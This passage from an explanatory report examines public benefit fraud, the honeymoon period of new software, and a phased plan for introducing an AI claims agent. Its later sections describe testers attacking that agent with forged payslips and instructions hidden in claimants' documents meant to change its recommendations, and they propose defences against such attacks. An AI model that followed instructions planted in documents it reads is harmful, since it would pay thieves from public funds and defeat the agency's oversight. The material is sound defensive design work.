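Attempts also grow as thieves learn that a scheme pays and tell others. Suppose thieves send 1,000 false claims in the first two weeks and the number doubles every two weeks. In a control gap of six weeks, they send 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000, or 7,000 claims. In a gap of 12 weeks, they send 63,000, nine times as many. At the 5% success rate, the agency loses $700,000 in six weeks and $6.3 million in 12. More than half of the claims arrive in the last two weeks, so closing the gap two weeks sooner would cut the loss by more than half.

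This calculation doesn't include launch time, which matters only if a rushed launch omits or weakens a check. Payment time matters because it affects how fast thieves learn. If slower payments made attempts double every four weeks instead of every two, thieves would send 14,000 claims in the 12 weeks.

Real attacks may grow more slowly than this. Detected fraud on electronic tax returns rose fourteenfold between 1990 and 1991, doubling about every 14 weeks. At that pace, a 12-week gap would allow only a little over twice as many false claims as a six-week one. Online benefits and social media have probably made thieves quicker since then, but nobody seems to have measured the rate well, so an agency cannot assume either rate.

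### Other explanations

The amount a thief can make from one identity matters, but the total size of a programme does not seem to. The stimulus and unemployment benefits paid out similar amounts, but thieves took far less from the stimulus. They could make many times more from each identity by claiming unemployment benefits. This cannot be the full explanation, because ordinary unemployment insurance paid the same supplement and had a much smaller amount of likely fraud.

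Self-certification explains that difference better, and the empty tick-boxes on tax returns also support this explanation. The studies of identity proofing and of paperwork for larger loans also found that adding a check reduced suspicious payments. But requiring documents is not enough if staff accept forgeries, as the insurance marketplaces did with GAO's invented applicants. The stimulus web form relied heavily on applicants' own word but led to no known large loss, probably because each identity could be paid only once.

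The IRS paid quickly despite old computers and thin staffing. Its systems did cause errors in 2020. For instance, it processed 2018 and 2019 returns at the same time, so the software could not detect that it had already paid some people who had married or divorced in between. But most of these errors were duplicate payments to real people rather than opportunities for organized fraud. Staffing matters more where everyone has to apply. The IRS flagged questionable returns equal to about 5% of those that came through the web form. If all 168 million payments in that round had required an application, and the IRS had flagged the same share, staff would have had 9 million cases to review instead of 457,000. Because the IRS sent money to people already on file, its investigators had a much smaller queue, while the states moved fraud staff to processing claims.

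This kind of theft almost always depends on cheap stolen data, which helps to explain its timing. The large attack on British tax credits came when criminals obtained identities in bulk. But in spring 2020 the same records were for sale to anyone who wanted to attack the stimulus form, unemployment benefits or disaster loans, so their price cannot explain why losses differed between programmes. It also does not explain frauds that use invented businesses, or frauds by brokers who already have their customers' details.

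These explanations complement each other more than they compete. A stolen record is worth buying only if a service will accept it as proof, and it is worth more if several services will pay out on it or if one will pay out every week.

### Programmes that nobody robbed

Almost all the programmes in the table are there because fraudsters stole from them. Auditors, journalists and courts write about large frauds, while a programme that launched in three weeks without trouble may leave no record beyond a press release. Looking only at defrauded programmes can make any feature they share seem dangerous.

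Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments launch 100 programmes quickly and 100 slowly, and that fraudsters steal from ten of the quick ones and five of the slow ones. Someone who studied only the 15 defrauded programmes would find that two-thirds had launched quickly. Quick launches would carry twice the risk of slow ones, but someone who didn't know that 90% of the quick programmes had avoided fraud might conclude that speed nearly always leads to it.

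The stimulus payments reduce this problem only slightly. They are a single case, and they are in the table because they were fast and thieves took little. They also went out during the same emergency, so they provide no evidence about ordinary years.

Comparisons are more reliable when they do not select cases by their losses. TIGTA audited the stimulus rounds whether or not anyone suspected a scandal, and neither the comparison of states' launch times nor the two screening studies picked cases by losses. All of these programmes still attracted thieves, so the evidence can show which agencies lost less but not how often a new programme escapes attack. Measuring that would require a list of every payment service a government has launched, with its launch time, checks and losses, and none of the sources here has one.

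### The quiet period of new software

Adversaries do not always strike before defenders are ready. New software contains the most undiscovered mistakes on the day of its release, but in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found that attackers usually need time to find them. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and several kinds of server software, and recorded when the public first learned of a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For half the releases, this took at least 110 days. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, which they call a "honeymoon". If flaws had turned up at a steady random rate, this would have happened about half the time, so the effect is real but moderate.

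They favour familiarity as the explanation, because attackers have to study a program before they can break it, and studying it takes longer than breaking it. In their data, 77% of first flaws had also been in earlier versions, where nobody had noticed them, so they were hardly easy to spot. The honeymoon was relatively shorter when the flaw was in old code that attackers had had years to learn. About a fifth of the time, a new release contained a flaw that was already public, so it had no honeymoon.

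The pattern may have other causes. A new release may have few users at first, which makes it a less rewarding target. The first discovery of a flaw may also attract other attackers. And the data record when flaws became public, but a criminal who finds one may keep it secret.

*Moving Targets*, a later study by Clark, Collis and colleagues, used the web browser Firefox to test what happens when software changes quickly. In 2011 its maker, Mozilla, began releasing a new version every six weeks, adding an average of 290,000 lines of code each time. It also kept a slow-changing version for large organisations, which got little except security fixes. Over the same period, 420 known flaws affected both versions, 45 affected only the fast one, and none affected only the slow one. On average, 3% of the flaws that affected a fast release were found in its new code while that release was current.

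The researchers concluded that rapid release had not made Firefox less secure and may have forced attackers to keep relearning it. But in their data, the average number of flaws disclosed per six-week period rose from 22 before the change to 30 after it. They report that most of these flaws were in older code and that the numbers varied widely.

#### Whether AI has ended it

Both studies predate AI agents that can read code, and an agent that learns an unfamiliar program in an hour could remove the advantage of being new. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied a decade of public records on software flaws. The number disclosed more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe flaws at least ten years old became several times as common. This suggests that difficulty and obscurity had been protecting old code too, and now protect it less. But the time from disclosure to attack had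 not changed noticeably.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives a more alarming figure for a similar interval. The median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The paper acknowledges that this does not show AI caused the fall, and that the sources for its dates use different definitions of an exploit. Part of the disagreement may come from timing, because a median already at zero in 2025 could not fall further in 2026. Neither study measured the honeymoon, the time from a program's release to its first known flaw, so it remains unclear how far AI has shortened it.

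#### Payment services

In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith (2010) asked whether honeymoons occur outside software. Electronic tax filing, the tax credits website and the Paycheck Protection Program all seem to have had one, since detected or suspected fraud was much lower at first than a year or more later.

A quiet period is most likely where the service has a defence that outsiders have to work out by trial and error, such as a new scoring system or a match against records they do not have. It is least likely where the weakness is public from the start, as it was in the one in five software releases that contained a known flaw. The weakness in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was public too, because anyone could read in the law that a claimant's word was enough. Thieves who had used stolen identities on tax returns already had the skills and data to make false claims. Likely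 fraud was common in the programme's first six months.

Claimants also have to understand the form they fill in, whereas Mozilla's users never needed to understand the code that changed every six weeks. Agencies publish guides, run helplines and explain refusals, and a thief can study all of this or have a chatbot do it. Changing the questions every six weeks would slow thieves down, but it would confuse Dana and the staff who answer Dana's calls. An agency can change its hidden checks often with much less trouble for honest people, as long as it first tests each change for false positives.

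An early run of clean months is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe, as HMRC found with its tax credits website.

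## How an agency can phase in an AI claims agent

A few months without trouble are weak evidence, so an agency needs a better reason to give an AI agent more claims. Official guidance tells managers to work out how thieves might attack a scheme before they launch it, but it offers less help with deciding when to expand.

### What the guidance requires

The main American guide is GAO's *A Framework for Managing Fraud Risks in Federal Programs* (2015). Managers who follow it assess the likelihood and impact of each fraud risk, check whether their existing controls are suitable and decide how much risk to tolerate. They record the results in a fraud risk profile, design controls to match, and evaluate and adapt them. A 2016 law required the White House budget office to build these practices into its guidelines for agencies, according to Government Executive's *New Approaches for Fighting Fraud*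 (2017). Agencies have been slow to follow them. In 2023 GAO listed five areas where they had more to do, and in 2025 the federal insurance marketplace was still relying on its 2018 assessment.

Britain ties fraud assessment more closely to a scheme's launch. During the pandemic, counter-fraud staff often heard about a scheme only after ministers had announced it. Departments must now complete an initial fraud impact assessment for any major new spending while they can still change the scheme's rules. The official responsible and the policy team rate a series of risk factors from very low to very high, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority, the government's counter-fraud body, reviews the result. The UK government's *Initial Fraud Impact Assessment (IFIA) Practice Note* (2024) warns that this assessment does not cover specific frauds or test controls, which a full assessment does later.

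This requirement might not cover an AI agent. The practice note defines major new spending as a programme that needs extra money or a new law, or that is innovative or contentious. Adding an agent to an existing benefit may need neither extra money nor a new law, so the assessment may depend on whether somebody calls the change innovative. The agency should do the assessment anyway, because the agent gives fraudsters something new to attack.

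Tom Hayhoe, whom the British government appointed to examine pandemic fraud, describes what happens without this work in HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025). The Bounce Back Loan Scheme lent £46.5 billion to small businesses, largely on self-certification and with a full government guarantee. It opened within two weeks of the Chancellor proposing it, and officials began a full fraud assessment five months later. Banks had lent around £29 billion before they could check whether a business already had a loan from another bank.

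Hayhoe recommends delivering ambitious programmes in phases, so that officials can apply the lessons of each phase to the next. In one group of pandemic business grants, 90% of the losses to fraud and error came from the first wave of schemes. In a fund for zoos, estimated fraud and error fell from 15.8% to 1.68% after auditors intervened and the department strengthened its controls. Because the controls changed too, these cases are better evidence for fixing a scheme between phases than for going slowly, though Hayhoe cites both as benefits of a slower pace.

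Hayhoe also wanted a "Challenge Champion" in crisis decisions, a person of equal rank whose job is to object, and money set aside at the start to recover wrong payments. In its *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), HM Treasury accepted the recovery money but only partly accepted the champion, arguing that it and risk officers already challenge decisions.

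British departments' counter-fraud work is improving from a low base. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling fraud and corruption against government* (2023), 27% of government bodies showed signs that their counter-fraud resources did not match their likely risk. The Public Sector Fraud Authority (2026) re-examined two organisations against the government's counter-fraud standard and found that both had improved. But only 60% of reviewed bodies were rated "Good" in at least half of the standard's sections, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government report shows quadrupling of detected fraud and error in two years*. The Government Counter Fraud Function (2026) was still working to improve fraud impact assessments and extend their use.

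### A good pilot and a bad launch

In 2024, HMRC ran a sensible pilot to find people who kept receiving Child Benefit after moving abroad, but the scheme it then launched was different. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families. For the pilot, the Home Office matched travel records with HMRC's claimants to find people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Before contacting anyone, HMRC staff checked payroll records for signs that the person still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people, and 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claim.

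When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use, and thought the check too complicated for temporary staff. HMRC also extended the matching from one year of travel to five. The letter it sent people about travel to most European countries was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions.

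HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately, cutting off many eligible families. The travel data recorded one mother as taking a flight while she was in hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. The auditors estimated that 38% of the cases were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. No single senior person was in charge, and the board that approved the expansion did not require HMRC to report changes to the process.

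HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It restarted in March 2026 with a payroll check and a limit of 50 new cases a week (later 100), and it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payment. HMRC later told MPs that it had kept numbers low until it was assured that the improvements worked.

The pilot's results applied only to the process HMRC had piloted. An AI agent can change with much less notice, for instance when the supplier updates the model or an employee rewrites its instructions.

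### An invented example

Suppose the hardship fund that pays Dana $400 a week receives 2,000 new claims a week. Staff spend 45 minutes on each claim, so the fund needs 40 people to process them. The fund buys an AI agent that reads the form and documents, compares them with wage records, and either recommends payment or passes the claim to staff. An employee approves every payment, and the agent never recommends a refusal. From past checks of randomly chosen claims, the fund knows that its staff wrongly pay about 4%.

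| Stage | What the agent does | What opens the stage | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run (12 weeks) | Reads every claim, but the staff who decide never see its recommendations | A finished fraud assessment and a named official who can stop the agent | The agent opens records it does not need or sends information out |
| Small payments (at least 10 weeks) | Recommends one week's payment on 100 randomly chosen claims a week | Wrong recommendations reliably below 4%; none of 300 planted attacks works | A hidden instruction changes a recommendation, or several claims lead to one bank account |
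| Wider use | Recommends payment on any new claim | Wrong payments still reliably below 4%; staff catch nine in ten planted mistakes; appeals answered within 10 days | Wrong payments rise above 4%, or claims or appeals wait too long for a person |

After any change to the model or its instructions, the agency returns the agent to a parallel run, which can be shorter if the change is small.

"Reliably" depends on the sample size. Suppose experienced staff investigate 600 claims from the parallel run and find that the agent wrongly recommended payment on 12 of them, or 2%. The true rate is then probably between 1.1% and 3.5%, so the agent passes. Two mistakes in 100 claims would also be 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 7%, so the fund should keep testing.

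The fund pays testers to attack the agent as thieves would, using forged payslips and instructions hidden in documents. If 1% of such attacks worked, the chance of 300 all failing would be only about 5%. The testers have to keep inventing new attacks, because real thieves will not limit themselves to those the agent has already withstood. Their attacks also test the agent during the quiet period, when real thieves may not have noticed it yet.

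During the small-payments stage, the agent can influence at most $40,000 a week. If thieves controlled all 100 of its claims, the fund would lose $400,000 in ten weeks. In wider use, one week's payments on all 2,000 claims come to $800,000. Choosing the 100 claims at random matters because a project team would tend to pick easy ones.

To test the staff, the fund plants recommendations that it knows are wrong, such as one that ignores a payslip, and counts how many the staff approve. This gives better evidence than asking caseworkers whether they rely on the tool too much, as the Home Office did in its asylum trials. The fund should also track how often the agent passes eligible claims to staff, since those claimants wait longer.

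These thresholds are illustrative. The fund should set its own before it sees any results, and someone outside the project should judge whether the agent has met them, because a manager who has already announced the savings is likely to accept a result that misses the threshold, such as 4.5%.

The closing rules also require enough staff to decide claims by hand. If the agent cuts the work on each claim to 15 minutes, 13 employees can handle all 2,000 weekly claims. But if the fund dismisses the other 27 and then has to switch the agent off, those 13 can decide only about 650 claims a week, so officials would be reluctant to stop the agent. The fund should keep most of the 27 through the early months of wider use, working on reviews and appeals.

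### Comparing the controls

The agent's stages limit how much can go wrong, but the fund still needs controls on the claims themselves.

| Control | What it stops | Cost to honest claimants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching data the agency already holds | Invented jobs and wages | Low unless the record is wrong | Good: likely fraud was much rarer in pandemic unemployment claims with wage records |
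| Asking for one ordinary document | Casual exaggeration | Some time; hard for people with few records | Good for American business loans, but AI makes forgery cheaper |
| Short hold on payment | Fraud that data arriving during the hold will expose | Days or weeks without money | Good for tax refunds once wage reports came early; weak in 1995, when the IRS checked few of the refunds it held |
| Limits on changes of bank details | Theft of a real claimant's payments | A delay for people who switch banks | An official's account, no controlled study |
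| Separating applicants' text from instructions | Hidden instructions to the agent | None | Laboratory tests, none on benefit claims |
| Paid attackers | Nothing directly, but they find weaknesses | None | GAO's invented insurance applicants exposed several |
| Random human review | Fraud that no filter looks for, once staff know about it | A call or letter for a few people | The basis of the best loss estimates, but nobody has measured the savings |
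| Shutting one channel | An attack in progress | High if no other route works | HMRC stopped the attack on its tax credits website |
| Prompt appeal | Wrong refusals and accusations | Little, if it is simple | Michigan reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed |

Data matching should usually come first, because it can help honest people as well as detect fraud. HMRC's payroll check spared 12% of the matched claimants an enquiry, and the agency noticed the check's value only after removing it.

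Limits on bank changes have some recent support. When someone changes the bank details on a monitored Social Security account, the agency automatically checks with the Treasury whether the new account looks legitimate. Bracken (2026), in *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*, quotes the Treasury official Justin Marsico as saying that this has stopped "tens of millions of dollars in fraud". The figure comes from an official describing the Treasury's own programme, but the check is cheap and affects only people who change accounts. The hardship fund could also message the claimant's old phone number and wait a few days.

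An agency that starts asking for proof above a certain amount should review more of the claims just below it. When American business loans above $150,000 required proof, some borrowers asked for slightly less. The researcher Daniel Gingerich calls clusters of requests like these "a good place to start looking for fraud" in the University of Virginia's *Pandemic Relief Efforts Help Prove Need for Stricter Applications* (2023).

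The fund has to do more than mark off the claimant's documents to keep a claims agent from treating their text as instructions. The agent should give the source of each fact in its summary, so that an employee can see whether Dana's wage came from the employer's report or from a payslip that Dana uploaded. The agent should also be unable to open other people's files or send messages, which limits the damage if it follows an instruction in a document.

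The fund will disrupt fewer honest claimants if it can switch off the agent but keep the online form open, with staff reading the claims. HMRC had to close its whole tax credits website in 2005 because the weakness was in the claim itself.

### Why some reviews must be random

If staff review only suspicious claims, the agency sees only the fraud it already knows how to find. Suppose the fund's filters set aside 100 of the 2,000 weekly claims and investigators find 40 frauds among them, so the fund reports a fraud rate of 2%. If investigators find only 20 a week the following month, the reported rate falls to 1%, whether thieves have given up or learned what the filters miss.

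To find out how much fraud its filters miss, the fund also reviews 40 randomly chosen claims a week from the 1,900 they passed. If it finds 12 frauds in the first 400, about 3% of the passed claims are fraudulent, or 57 a week, which would mean the filters miss more than half of the fraud. With a sample of 400, the true number could be from 33 to 98 a week, but even 33 would nearly double the fund's estimate.

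HMRC had long used risk to choose which Child Benefit claims to investigate, but this did not reliably identify people who had moved abroad, and wrong payments could continue for years.

As Sparrow advised, the reviewer should contact somebody outside the claim, such as the employer. The sample should include claims that the agent recommended for payment. If the fund instead adjusts the agent using only the frauds its filters caught, the agent will miss the same kinds of fraud that the filters miss.

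Random review is an obvious target for cuts because 40 reviews a week, at two hours each, occupy about two employees, and most of the claims they read will be honest. The British government usually expects work on fraud and error to return at least £3 for every £1 spent. Random review may well fail that test if managers count only the money it recovers, so they should budget for it as a measurement cost.

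### The case against caution

Phasing in the agent carefully delays payments to honest people. If the agent would let the fund pay a week sooner, a 12-week parallel run makes 24,000 people wait an extra week for their first $400, and some of them will miss the rent. Hayhoe accepts that officials in some pandemic schemes took a high risk of fraud because speed was necessary.

In an emergency, the fund can stage the payments instead of admitting claimants in stages. It could quickly pay every plausible claimant one week's benefit, limit each identity to one payment, and check the rest of the claim before paying more. Thieves would still take some of the first payments, but a stolen identity would be worth $400 instead of thousands.

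Fees and in-person checks are harder to defend, because they also deter people with valid claims. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even keep, paperwork that stops eligible people from applying. An agency may therefore keep an anti-fraud barrier after the fraud has ended, because turning away honest claimants also saves money. Schmitz and colleagues want agencies to identify their most exposed services in advance and work out which defences the law allows, so that they don't have to resort to the quickest one.

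Agencies also tend to underestimate the burden on claimants. HMRC expected eligible families to face little paperwork, but handled more than 22,500 calls about its 23,794 enquiries. It pointed out that complaints and compensation had stayed low, with £3,200 paid to 51 people by April 2026. These low figures are weak evidence that the enquiries did little harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated.

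### Sharing data between agencies

Several of the cheapest controls depend on records that another agency holds, and in 2026 officials in both countries pressed for easier access. Marsico complained that the Privacy Act of 1974 seems almost "designed" to make sharing data about fraud difficult. Agencies can use the Treasury's Do Not Pay service to check a person or company before paying them. The share of government programmes that had fully signed up rose from 4% in 2025 to 99% in October 2026, but these figures do not show how often programmes use the service or what it stops.

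In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, a commentary for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Weidinger (2026) argues that linked data should cover temporary recession programmes as well as permanent ones. Pandemic fraud supports this, since thieves used one identity in many states and few states compared their claims with each other's. Weidinger also cites the 36% improper payment rate in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, but this is weaker evidence because the rate does not measure fraud.

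In Britain the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) estimated that fraud and error cost taxpayers £55 billion to £81 billion in 2023–24 and called data analytics vital. Hayhoe reports that 63% of councils saw their lack of powers to obtain data as a major barrier. But Arts Council England, which gave out pandemic grants, struggled to get timely data from HMRC even after HMRC had confirmed that sharing it was legal. The government is now reviewing its code of practice on data sharing.

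One objection to sharing data is consent. People give an agency their details for one purpose, and the Privacy Act restricts the government from using them for others. Since 2025, several federal agencies have faced lawsuits for alleged violations of the Act, mostly over the Department of Government Efficiency. Security is another concern. Computer Weekly's *NAO says government should employ data analytics to tackle fraud* reported the auditors' warning that a fraudster who gets into one system could reach several others through shared data. The insurance brokers who could look up any customer's income had that kind of access legally.

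Shared records can also be wrong, or correct but misleading. Some people flew out of Northern Ireland, came home through Dublin and crossed the land border, so the Home Office's data showed them leaving and never returning. HMRC had a legal basis for the data match and had run the pilot the law required, but families still lost their payments.

The two sides are closer on how much data has to move. Social Security can learn whether a bank account looks legitimate without a copy of the Treasury's files. The hardship fund could likewise ask the tax authority whether Dana had wages in March and get back a yes or no, with a log of who asked. This would answer much of the security objection and some of the consent objection. Because the answer could be wrong, the fund should show it to Dana and allow a month to dispute it before stopping any payment, as HMRC now does.
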